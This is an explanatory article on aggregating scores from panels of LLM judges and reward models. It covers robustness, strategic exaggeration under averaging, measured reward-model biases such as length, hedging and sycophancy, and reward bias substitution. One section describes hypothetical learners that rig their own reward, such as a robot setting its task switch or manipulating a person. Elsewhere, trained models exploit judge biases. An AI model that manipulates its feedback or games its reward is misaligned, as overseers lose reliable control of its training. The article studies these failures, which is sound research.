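# Combining AI Assessments When the Assessors Are Biased and Exaggerate

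## Panels of AI assessors and the rules that combine their scores

A panel of AI assessors is a group of AI models that score the same piece of work separately. The work may be an exam essay, a medical diagnosis, a computer program or an answer written by another AI model. A fixed procedure called the aggregation rule, usually the mean or the median, then combines their scores into one. The choice of rule matters because panel members can be wrong in different ways. A member's scores may scatter around the right score, or they may be consistently too high or too low. A member may also submit a score more extreme than its actual assessment to move the result.

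The panel members are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to text. Researchers call using them as assessors "LLM-as-a-judge". *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) defines such a judge as a language model together with a rubric and a parser. The rubric is the written instructions that specify what to score and on what scale. The parser is a small program that extracts the score from the model's written reply. When the parser cannot read a reply, it commonly enters a zero, and the panel then has a score that no model gave.

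### Why AI models do the scoring, and why in groups

People usually turn to AI assessors because there is too much for humans to grade. Developers revise a model repeatedly and need graders after each revision, and Acharya and colleagues point out that human evaluation does not scale to that cycle. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), which compares ten models on hospital cases, used three AI models as graders because expert panels could not score every prediction. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, report that AI scoring is used in training, in benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and in checks on finished applications. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) adds data labelling to these uses. AI assessors could also mark exams, and *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares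 26 AI judges with three human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam.

A single AI judge has biases that remain however many times it scores the same answer. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that the ranking of models changed drastically depending on which model judged them. On one of their test sets, each model that also served as a judge gave itself a higher score, relative to the human graders' score, than any other judge gave it. Their panel of three smaller models, each from a different company, agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 alone did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

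The argument for larger panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. If each voter is right more often than chance and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added. But AI models do not err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one nine-member panel is worth roughly two independent votes.

The effect of an error depends on how the combined score is used, for example to give a verdict or to rank models. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept a generated program only when every judge approves it, so one mistaken rejection blocks a good program. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the combined score to rank 26 models on simulated legal consultations. Their panel has three judges and excludes any judge made by the developer of the model under test.

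The score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher. Errors in the score then change the model itself, not just its place in a ranking, because training pushes it towards whatever the judges overrate. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on medical questions under several different judges. Under one judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with about 4% before training. Taking a plain average of two judges' scores did not help much. The model trained on the average scored 0.307 on a health benchmark, between the 0.296 and 0.338 scored by the models trained on each judge alone.

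### True value, assessment, target and report

A submitted score can differ from the submitter's opinion, so four quantities need separate names. The *true value* is the score the work deserves by the standard in force. A *reporter* is any person or model that submits a score, and its *assessment* is its estimate of the true value. Its *target* is the combined score it prefers, and its *report* is the number it submits.

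Suppose a teacher sits on a committee that is marking an essay whose true value is 0.70. She reads it a little generously, so her assessment is 0.74. The writer is her pupil, and her target for the committee's final score is 0.80. She expects her colleagues to score the essay lower, so she reports 0.95, which is the only one of these numbers the committee sees.

Saying that an AI model "wants" the combined score to be near some value means that its reports vary as they would if it had picked them to bring the score there. This doesn't imply anything about inner experience.

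The true value is often the hardest of the four to determine. Acharya and colleagues treat it as unobservable and use reference labels, such as human annotations, in its place. Even human experts may not agree on a single standard. In the Thai bar-exam study, the human examiners split two to one on three contested marks.

Two equations separate the ways in which a report can depart from the true value:

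- assessment = true value + bias + random error
- report = target + exaggeration

*Random error* changes from one scoring to the next. If *n* reporters make independent errors, each with variance σ², the error of their mean has variance σ²/*n*, so averaging five reporters cuts the variance to a fifth. The same applies when one judge scores an answer several times. Lail and Markham combined repeated scoring with more specific criteria and raised a judge's accuracy on a benchmark to as much as 85.8%, 13.5 percentage points above their baseline.

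*Bias* is a systematic difference between a reporter's scores and the quantity they are meant to measure, and averaging does not shrink it. If five judges are each 0.05 too strict, their mean and median are also 0.05 too strict. The three-model jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* was consistently stricter than the human experts, and the researchers later calibrated it against 300 expert scores. A judge can be biased without having an incentive to be. For example, it may overrate long answers even if it has nothing to gain from their length.

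*Exaggeration* means reporting a score beyond one's own target in order to pull the combined score towards that target. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) gives the example of a building whose manager sets a common temperature by averaging the occupants' answers to a survey. An occupant who likes a fairly warm room can name a much higher temperature than she likes, which moves the average towards her ideal. Even an assessor that only wants the result to match its honest assessment has the same reason to exaggerate whenever it expects the others to pull the mean away from that assessment.

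An observer can therefore infer little from a single report of 0.95 about whether random error, bias or exaggeration produced it. The cause still matters because the remedies differ. Collecting more scores reduces random error, and calibrating against trusted scores can reduce a stable bias. Neither removes the incentive to exaggerate, which comes from the aggregation rule.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean on one example

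Five reporters score a piece of work on a scale from 0 to 1. Their targets are 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.98, and for now each reports its target.

The *mean* is the sum of the reports divided by their number, here 3.70 / 5 = 0.74. The *median* is the middle report when they are sorted, here 0.70. The *trimmed mean* is the mean after removing a set number of the highest and lowest reports. Removing one from each end gives (0.66 + 0.70 + 0.74) / 3 = 0.70.

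The report of 0.98 accounts for the whole gap between the mean and the other two results. The remaining four reports average 0.68. The statistician Francis Galton objected to averages for this reason in his 1907 paper "One Vote, One Value". According to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he had in mind juries that assess damages and committees that fix a sum of money, where every member ought to have equal authority. He wrote that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a line quoted in the biography's chapter *Statistical Investigations*. He argued that a majority of the voters would oppose any result other than the median as too high or too low.

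The fifth reporter may be a crank, as Galton assumed of outlying voters, or may have noticed a merit that the other four missed. The five numbers alone are not enough to tell which. If the fifth reporter did notice such a merit, the median and the trimmed mean discard the best information on the panel. The median also usually has a somewhat larger error than the mean when errors are purely random.

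The definitions leave a few choices open. Acharya and colleagues trim the reports farthest from the mean, so two dropped reports could both come from the same end, although in the example the two versions give the same result. When the number of reports is even, the median is usually taken to be the midpoint of the two middle reports, which for a panel of two is the mean. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that four judges split evenly, and so left the median undetermined, on 7.4% to 22.9% of the pairs that a panel scored. The study therefore gives results for both the lower and the upper of the two middle scores. Caragiannis and colleagues show that an assessor can gain by misreporting when the midpoint is used, but not when the lower or upper median is used.

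Panels combine their judges' scores in different ways. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI systems, lets users pick the mean or the median and also provides a trimmed mean. Verga and colleagues used a majority vote on right-or-wrong questions but averaged scores on a scale of 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority on the longer scale. Zhang and colleagues take the median of three judges and use the mean when a judge abstains. They reason that if two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, the majority's score, while the mean is 0.67, which no judge gave.

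They also compared the two rules on 168,383 sets of three scores. When scoring whether a legal memo dealt with the right issues, the rules gave results that differed by more than 0.05 in 51% of cases. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* found no clear advantage in the median, because its three judges agreed so closely. Neither comparison shows which rule is more accurate, but together they show that the choice matters when judges disagree. Close agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the three judges in that jury agreed closely and were still too strict.

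### Bad reports, and reasons to send them

Anyone choosing a rule has to consider how far a bad report can move the result and whether the rule gives assessors a reason to send bad reports.

Suppose the parser cannot read the fifth reporter's reply and enters 0 instead of 0.98. The mean falls from 0.74 to 0.544, while the median and the trimmed mean both fall only from 0.70 to 0.66. Acharya and colleagues found that parsers failed on an average of 0.6% of items in one dataset and 3.4% in another, where their smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual items.

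Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can move the combined score without limit. For the mean of *n* reports it is 1/*n*, because one extreme report is enough, and for the median it is about 1/2 (*MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design*, 2024). With five reporters, it takes one corrupted report to move the mean without limit and three to move the median. The trimmed mean takes two, because trimming removes only one of them.

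Acharya and colleagues conclude that a single faulty judge can bias a mean without bound, however large the panel. The result is mathematically correct, but the proof lets the faulty score grow with the size of the panel, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. On such a scale, one judge in five can shift the mean by at most 0.2. If the true value is 0.70 and one judge in five returns a false zero a third of the time, the mean is about 0.05 too low on average, which could still reverse a close ranking.

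Reporters that work as intended can still have an incentive to misreport. Under the mean, the result is 0.74, and the reporter with target 0.70 could lower it to exactly 0.70 by reporting 0.50, if the others kept their reports the same. Under the median, the result is 0.70, and the reporter with target 0.74 cannot bring it any closer to its target, because a higher report leaves the median unchanged and a report below 0.70 moves it further away. A rule is *strategyproof* if no reporter can ever gain by reporting anything but its target. The usual theory assumes *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that a reporter likes the result less the further it is from the target in either direction.

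A rule that resists bad data can still leave reporters a reason to send it. The trimmed mean drops the most extreme reports, but a reporter can shift the result by exaggerating without becoming one of the extremes. With truthful reports, the rule drops 0.62 and 0.98 and gives (0.66 + 0.70 + 0.74) / 3 = 0.70. If the reporter with target 0.74 submits 0.86 instead, the same two reports drop out and the result is (0.66 + 0.70 + 0.86) / 3 = 0.74, which is that reporter's target.

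A rule can also remove any gain from misreporting and still be vulnerable to errors. If the result is the highest report, no reporter can gain by misreporting, because a reporter whose target is below the result can only raise it, and the result already matches the top reporter's target. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the same is true of every rule that picks the report at a fixed rank. But a single faulty number can push the highest report up without limit.

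| Rule | Reports equal to targets | Highest report replaced by 0 | Breakdown point, five reporters | Can a reporter gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.544 | 1/5 | Yes |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.66 | 3/5 | No |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.70 | 0.66 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Highest report | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1/5 | No |

A rule can also have one of the two properties without the other when each report consists of several numbers. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves that no colluding minority can move a popular extension of the median to that setting arbitrarily far, but that the extension is not strategyproof. Having both properties does not make a rule good, either. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) observe in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* that a rule that returns the same constant whatever anyone reports is perfectly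 strategyproof, but such a rule is useless.

Mathematical analysis can establish how far bad reports move the result of a given rule. It can
establish whether reporters have an incentive to misreport only if their preferences are of the assumed kind, and it cannot show whether people or AI models notice the opportunity and take it. In a laboratory, an experimenter can assign each participant a target and compare it directly with the report, though the stakes are usually small. In field data the stakes are real, but the targets cannot be observed. Chen and colleagues cite the fashion chain Zara, which predicted demand at each shop partly from what the shop's managers requested. Popular items were scarce, and there is ample evidence that many managers distorted their requests to get more of what they needed. In tests on AI panels, human reference scores show how far a judge's report is from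 the standard, but that distance alone does not show what result, if any, the judge was aiming for.

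## What counts as a bias in a source of reward

Reference scores can show how far a judge's scores are from a standard, but someone has to choose the standard first. That choice matters a lot when the scores serve as rewards. A *reward source* is anything that supplies scores that developers use to train or select an AI system. It may be a human rater, an AI judge or a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which outputs people or other judges prefer. The standard for its scores could be the true value of the output, the judgement of a chosen group of people, or the source's own considered judgement, meaning the score it would give if nothing irrelevant influenced it.

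### One score and three standards

Suppose a health service trains a reward model on its users' choices between answers. Two answers to a question are equally correct, but one has 100 words and the other has 300. The service's official standard counts only correctness, so both have a true value of 0.70. The users like the extra explanation and on average give the short answer 0.65 and the long one 0.80. The reward model has learned to give exactly these scores. It therefore overrates the long answer by 0.10 relative to the true value, but has no bias relative to the users' judgement.

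To apply the third standard, researchers need a second assessment from the same source. If an AI judge first gives the long answer 0.80, but gives it 0.70 when it has to check each point against its rubric, its first score is 0.10 higher than its considered judgement. A reward model returns only a number, so researchers have to compare its scores with and without the suspected influence.

A common example is a bias toward length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer more detailed answers, which are also longer. A reward model that learns to reward length itself will overrate padding, which is a bias even by the standard of people who like detail.

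A judge's low score for an essay can reflect either an error by the judge or the judge's values. If the judge misread a date, it would raise the score once someone pointed out the mistake. A judge that marks an essay down for length because it prefers brevity would give the same score even if it knew every fact, and whether that preference is a bias depends on whose values the score should express. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, call reward models "inherently non-neutral value functions" because developers design and train them to encode specific objectives.

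Averaging two judges' scores can improve an estimate only if both judges are estimating the same quantity. If they have different goals, the mean is a compromise that may not be close to what either goal calls for.

It can be hard to tell which case applies. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say so only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake in moments of weakness. Her words and her behaviour are both evidence of her preferences, but at least one of them is misleading if taken at face value.

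### Offsets, stretched scales and irrelevant features

A simple equation covers the most common forms of bias:

score = *a* + *b* × true value + *c* × irrelevant feature + random error

An unbiased source has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. A nonzero *a* is a constant offset, as with a judge that is always 0.05 too strict. A *b* above 1 stretches the scale, and a *b* between 0 and 1 compresses it. A nonzero *c* means the source rewards or penalises something that should not count, such as length.

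Suppose two sources score three answers, X, Y and Z. The first gives them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The table shows what happens to the mean when only the second source changes.

| Change to the second source | Its scores for X, Y, Z | Mean of both sources | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.50 | Y |
| Add 0.2 to every score | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.60 | Y |
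| Multiply every score by 10 | 3, 6, 7 | 1.90, 3.30, 3.65 | Z |
| Halve the distance of every score from 0.5 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.575, 0.45 | X |
| Add 0.2 to X alone, for its length | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.50 | X |

In every row, the second source alone still ranks Z first, Y second and X last. A test of its rankings would therefore detect none of these changes, although three of them change which answer wins.

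The offset doesn't change the ranking, but it can change which answers pass if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.62, no answer passes before the offset, and both X and Y pass after it. An offset can change a ranking, though, if the source scores only some of the answers. This can happen on panels that bar a judge from scoring its own developer's model, because a strict judge then lowers the mean of every model except its developer's.

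Multiplying the second source's scores by ten gives it ten times the weight in the sum, so the option it scores highest wins. Such a large factor is possible only when scores have no fixed limits, as is usual for reward models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect is milder but still common, because some judges use more of the scale than others. A judge whose scores run from 0.6 to 0.8 has much less influence on the ranking than one whose scores run from 0.1 to 0.9.

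Reward models often have no natural common unit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward. Error-free comparisons of two courses of behaviour cannot reveal its scale, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves every comparison unchanged. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the frequency of their mistakes reveals how far apart the options are, but this depends heavily on having the right model of their mistakes.

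The scale of rewards can matter even with a single source. A common way of training language models rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard result that such training ideally multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and two answers start out equally likely but have rewards that differ by 0.2, the higher-reward answer ends up about 1.2 times as likely as the other. If all rewards are ten times as large, it ends up about 7.4 times as likely. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a question changes nothing, because the constant cancels out.

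### Combining two sources that conflict

If Alice's words and behaviour suggest different reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each outcome), an AI system that serves her has to combine the evidence from both. The textbook method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the likelihood of the evidence from each source, given that candidate.

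Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that this fails when a source is *misspecified*, meaning it rests on a false assumption about how its evidence arose. Suppose the likelihoods based on Alice's words are 0.98 for toast, 0.0001 for cake and 0.02 for pasta, and those based on her behaviour are 0.0001, 0.98 and 0.02. The products are about 0.0001 for toast, 0.0001 for cake and 0.0004 for pasta. If the three were equally probable beforehand, pasta now has a probability of about 67%, even though neither source gave it much support.

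They would rather have the system become less certain when its sources conflict. They set out four desiderata for the resulting probability distribution over reward functions:

- It should include every reward function that takes the weight of each feature from one source or the other, in case the sources are wrong about different features.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, the system should also consider flights of middling price and length.
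- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should lead to it too.
- The behaviours that the two sources favour should come up about equally often.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines two reward functions by mixing the behaviour they produce instead of their numbers. It draws a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of behaviours, with about 30% from an agent pursuing the first reward function and the rest from an agent pursuing the second. It then finds the single reward function that best explains the whole set as the work of one agent. Repeating this with new proportions produces a distribution over reward functions.

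Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any reward function in this distribution earns at least as much true reward, on average, as one following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is modest, because MIRD keeps any bad behaviour that both sources favour.

MIRD meets the last two desiderata but not the first, and it fails the second if the sources conflict on more than one feature. A variant called MIRD-IF, which mixes the sources feature by feature, meets the first two but only a weak version of the third. The researchers illustrated the difference in a small simulated kitchen, where one source strongly rewarded cake, the other strongly rewarded toast, and both mildly rewarded pasta. MIRD favours making dough, which both cake and toast need. MIRD-IF favours leaving the flour untouched, because it allows for the possibility that only the pasta is wanted.

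In another test, one reward was much larger than the other, with toast worth 1 and cake worth between 0.01 and 0.7. The larger reward overwhelmed the smaller one least often under MIRD and MIRD-IF. Adding the two reward functions, which is common practice, doesn't protect against this. But the kitchen is a toy problem with known rules, and running MIRD in a realistic setting could take too much computation to be practical.

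### Biases measured in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several biases and stated a standard for each bias. Four were recent models near the top of a public leaderboard. The fifth was older and based on the language model DeBERTa.

| Possible bias | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding a correct answer should not affect whether it beats a wrong one | The older model favoured padding, and several newer ones penalised it |
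| Hedging | A correct answer should beat a wrong one even if it expresses doubt | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt |
| Position | The order of the options should not matter | Results varied by 2% to 28% with position |
| Agreement with the user | A wrong suggestion should not change a choice the model gets right without it | The models sided with the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases |
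| Style | Reward should not depend on how typical an answer is of a particular language model | Average correlations were 0.08 to 0.12, and some individual ones were 0.2 to 0.4 |

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a version of the correct answer padded from an average of 171 words to 477. The older model did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length, but it often chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one. The newer models had the opposite bias, apparently because their developers overcorrected when selecting training data to remove a preference for long answers. Averaging all five models would partly cancel these opposite biases, but it would not cancel the preference for confident wrong answers over hesitant wrong ones, because all five models had it.

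The test of agreement with the user comes closest to measuring a source against its own considered judgement. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so ignorance cannot explain a switch to the wrong answer. The style result is harder to interpret, because a correlation between reward and one language model's style could mean that the reward model gives higher scores to familiar phrasing or that answers in that style are better.

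Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the biases by removing the corresponding signals from the reward models' internal calculations. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and position. But they could not make the models side less with users who were wrong without also affecting agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

### When a correction shifts the bias

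Developers usually audit a correction by running the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. But the AI system produces new answers as it trains. If the correction removes the reward for one irrelevant feature, the system may start to exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*.

They demonstrated it by training a small language model with one of the reward models from the earlier study, and subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They did four training runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and did not change accuracy on a multiple-choice test. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence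 rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was the cause.

A likely explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since having less room to answer may also have contributed.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no audit of this kind can always detect the problem. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, the same correction and the same audited answers. Only the language model from which training starts is different. Every audit score is then identical in all four cases, even if the auditors know the true value of every answer. Yet training has four different outcomes:

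- The true reward rises and no other bias changes.
- The true reward rises, but another bias changes too.
- The true reward fails to rise, and another bias changes.
- The true reward falls although no other bias changes, because the correction went too far.

The proof shows only that an audit can fail. Some evidence of how often this happens comes from a published correction for length bias, which the researchers retested on five reward models. Across a pool of answers to many questions, the correction appeared to work, reducing the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

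To tell the four outcomes apart, developers need to train the system with and without the correction and compare the resulting answers. They must measure both the true reward and the irrelevant features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to certify a successful correction. Even a full comparison covers only the features that someone thought to measure, and it needs a good estimate of the true reward, which developers often lack.

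### Rigged learning

So far the learner has exploited a source's bias but has been unable to change the source's feedback. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used "bias" for a problem that arises when the learner can change that feedback. In *Rigged reward learning*, he imagines a domestic robot with a switch that determines whether it should tidy or cook. A person is supposed to set the switch, but the robot expects more reward from cooking, so it may set the switch to "cook" itself or manipulate the person into doing so.

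Armstrong called a learning process biased if the learner's own actions can change the expected outcome of the learning. He later renamed this "rigging" because "bias" already had too many meanings. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal definition. Let *R* be the reward function that the learner ends up with, and let a policy be a rule for choosing actions. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the learning, the following holds for every pair of policies π and π′:

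E(*R* | π) = E(*R* | π′)

Rigging is different from bias in the sense used above. A judge that is always 0.05 too strict is biased, but the learner cannot rig the process if it has no way to affect the judge. A learner that can choose between two raters can rig the process by asking the one whose values are easier to satisfy, even if both raters report their own values accurately.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will pursue whatever career a parent recommends. The mother will say banker, which brings a reward of 10, and the father will say doctor, which brings 1. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking her is worse than asking him under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. In a simulation where both parents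 would say doctor, the learner avoided asking either and went directly to the banker's money.

A learner can still influence an unriggable process. If the robot's owner is equally likely to choose tidying or cooking in an hour, the robot could set the switch at random now and gain an extra hour of work. Both tasks remain equally likely, but the owner no longer decides. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, *uninfluenceable*, which requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change.

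One way to achieve this is to tie the reward to what would have happened without the agent. For example, the agent could be told to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched it on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would have contained. The drawback is that developers have to settle much more in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

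## Why averaging rewards exaggeration

When a panel averages its members' reports, each of the *n* reports has a weight of 1/*n*. If the mean differs from a member's target, that member can always move the mean closer to the target by changing its report, unless the report is already at an end of the scale.

### The best report for one member

Suppose a reporter has target *t* and knows that the other reports add up to *S*. If it reports *r*, the result is (*r* + *S*)/*n*. This equals *t* when

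*r* = *nt* − *S*

On a scale from 0 to 1, the reporter submits 0 if this number is negative and 1 if it is above 1, which brings the result as close to the target as the scale allows. Game theorists call the report that serves a reporter best, given what the others do, its *best response*.

If *m* is the mean of the other reports, the same formula becomes *r* = *m* + *n*(*t* − *m*). The reporter has to report a value *n* times as far from *m* as its target is, because its report counts for only 1/*n* of the result. If the first four of the five reporters report their targets of 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, their mean is 0.68. The fifth reporter's target of 0.98 is 0.30 higher, so it would need to report 0.68 + 5 × 0.30 = 2.18, but the highest value it can report is 1.

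### When all five exaggerate

Now let all five start by reporting their targets and then take turns switching to their best response.

| Reporter that moves | New report | Mean after the move |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.740 |
| Target 0.98 | 1 | 0.744 |
| Target 0.62 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Target 0.74 | 1 | 0.672 |
| Target 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.700 |
| Target 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.660 |
| Target 0.70 | 1 | 0.692 |
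| Target 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.660 |

The reports are now 0, 0.30, 1, 1 and 1. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no reporter can gain by changing only its own report. The reporter with target 0.62 wants a lower result but already reports 0. The reporter with target 0.66 has exactly the result it wants. The other three want a higher result but already report 1.

In equilibrium, almost every reporter reports 0 or 1. If a reporter's target is above the result and its report is below 1, it can bring the result closer to its target by reporting a little more. So every reporter with a target above the result reports 1, and likewise every reporter with a target below it reports 0. Only a reporter whose target equals the result can report something in between. Renault and Trannoy (2003) use this argument in their proof in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*.

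The result fell from 0.74 to 0.66 even though three of the five exaggerated upwards. The reporter with target 0.98 could raise its report by only 0.02, while the reporter with target 0.62 could lower its report by 0.62. Galton's crank therefore loses most of its extra influence once everyone exaggerates. The reports also stop showing how much the panel disagrees. Four of the five targets are within 0.12 of one another, but anyone who saw only the reports would think the panel was sharply divided.

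### The median behind the strategic mean

The equilibrium result is the median of the *n* targets and the *n* − 1 fixed numbers 1/*n*, 2/*n*, up to (*n* − 1)/*n*. The fixed numbers are called *phantom reports* because they enter the median as if extra reporters had submitted them. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, state this formula for reporters who know one another's targets and have single-peaked preferences.

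With five reporters, the phantom reports are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The full list in order is

0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.62, **0.66**, 0.70, 0.74, 0.8, 0.98

and its middle value is 0.66, as in the table of moves.

To prove this, let *y* be the equilibrium result, and suppose *k* reporters have targets above it. All *k* of them report 1, so *y* is at least *k*/*n*, which leaves at most *n* − 1 − *k* phantom reports above *y*. Adding the *k* targets gives at most *n* − 1 values above *y*. By the same argument, at most *n* − 1 values are below it. The list has 2*n* − 1 values, and *y* is one of them, because if no target equals *y*, then every report is 0 or 1 and their mean is a multiple of 1/*n*. So *y* must be the middle value.

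Renault and Trannoy give an example where the result equals no voter's target. Four voters have targets of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Two report 0 and two report 1, so the result is 0.5, which is a phantom report.

The equilibrium result is always unique. It also withstands collusion, since no group of reporters can all benefit by changing their reports together. If the reporters have unequal weights, the phantom reports become cumulative weights, summed in order from the highest target to the lowest. For example, suppose the reporter with target 0.98 has a weight of 0.40 and the other four have 0.15 each. The phantom reports are then 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, and the result is 0.70, compared with 0.80 if all five reported their targets.

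Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, extends the formula from the mean to any rule that treats reporters alike, can produce every value on the scale, responds continuously to each report and always rises when a report rises. The phantom reports are then the rule's results when 1, 2, up to *n* − 1 reporters are at the top of the scale and the rest are at the bottom.

Suppose a designer notices that reports are too high and squares the mean to bring the result down. The phantom reports become 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. The four reporters with the highest targets all report 1, the fifth reports 0, and the result is 0.8² = 0.64. If all five had reported their targets, the squared mean would have been about 0.55. Squaring moves the phantom reports but does not recover the mean of the targets, and Yamamura's theorem implies that no rule of this kind can do so in general.

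The theorem requires that the result rise whenever any report rises, which excludes the median. If three reporters all submit the same number, none of them can move the median alone, so any number can be an equilibrium. The requirement also excludes trimmed means, because a dropped report can rise without changing the result.

A designer could also collect the targets and apply the phantom median directly, since medians with fixed phantom reports are strategyproof, as Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) finds that evenly spaced phantom reports keep the worst-case result closer to the mean than any other placement does. Many panels keep the ordinary mean anyway. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) argues that they often do so deliberately, accepting some misreporting in exchange for a better estimate.

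### How far the result can move

Strategic averaging can shift the result only so far from the mean target. If the equilibrium result is *y*, at least a share *y* of the reporters have targets of *y* or more, because everyone else reports 0. The mean target is therefore at least *y*². At most a share *y* of the reporters have targets above *y*, because all of those report 1, so the mean target is at most *y* + (1 − *y*)*y*. Rearranging the two inequalities gives the bounds that Renault and Trannoy derive for large groups:

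1 − √(1 − mean target) ≤ *y* ≤ √(mean target)

If the mean target is 0.5, the result is between about 0.29 and 0.71, so it can be off by up to 0.21. With the same mean, the plain median of the targets could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Renault and Trannoy describe 0.21 as the largest possible distortion, but their bounds allow slightly more. For example, if half of the reporters have a target of 0 and half have 0.5, the mean target is 0.25. The first half reports 0 and the second half reports 1, so the result is 0.5, which is 0.25 above the mean target.

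This example also shows that reporters with targets near the middle of the scale gain, because they have a lot of room to exaggerate, while those with targets near an end have little.

Renault and Trannoy point to a French tax as evidence that people do report extremes. French firms must pay a training tax but can choose which schools and programmes receive the money. The share each school or programme receives is in effect an average of the firms' choices, weighted by their tax bills. Most firms, especially small ones, give everything to one institution. This fits the theory, although a firm may also pick a single school because it is less work or it only hires from that school.

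### One exaggerator among candid reporters

So far every reporter has exaggerated. If only one exaggerates and the other four report their targets, the outcome depends on which reporter exaggerates and on whether the scale has limits.

| Target of the only exaggerator | Its report, scale 0 to 1 | Result | Its report, no limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
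| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.744 | 2.18 | 0.98 |

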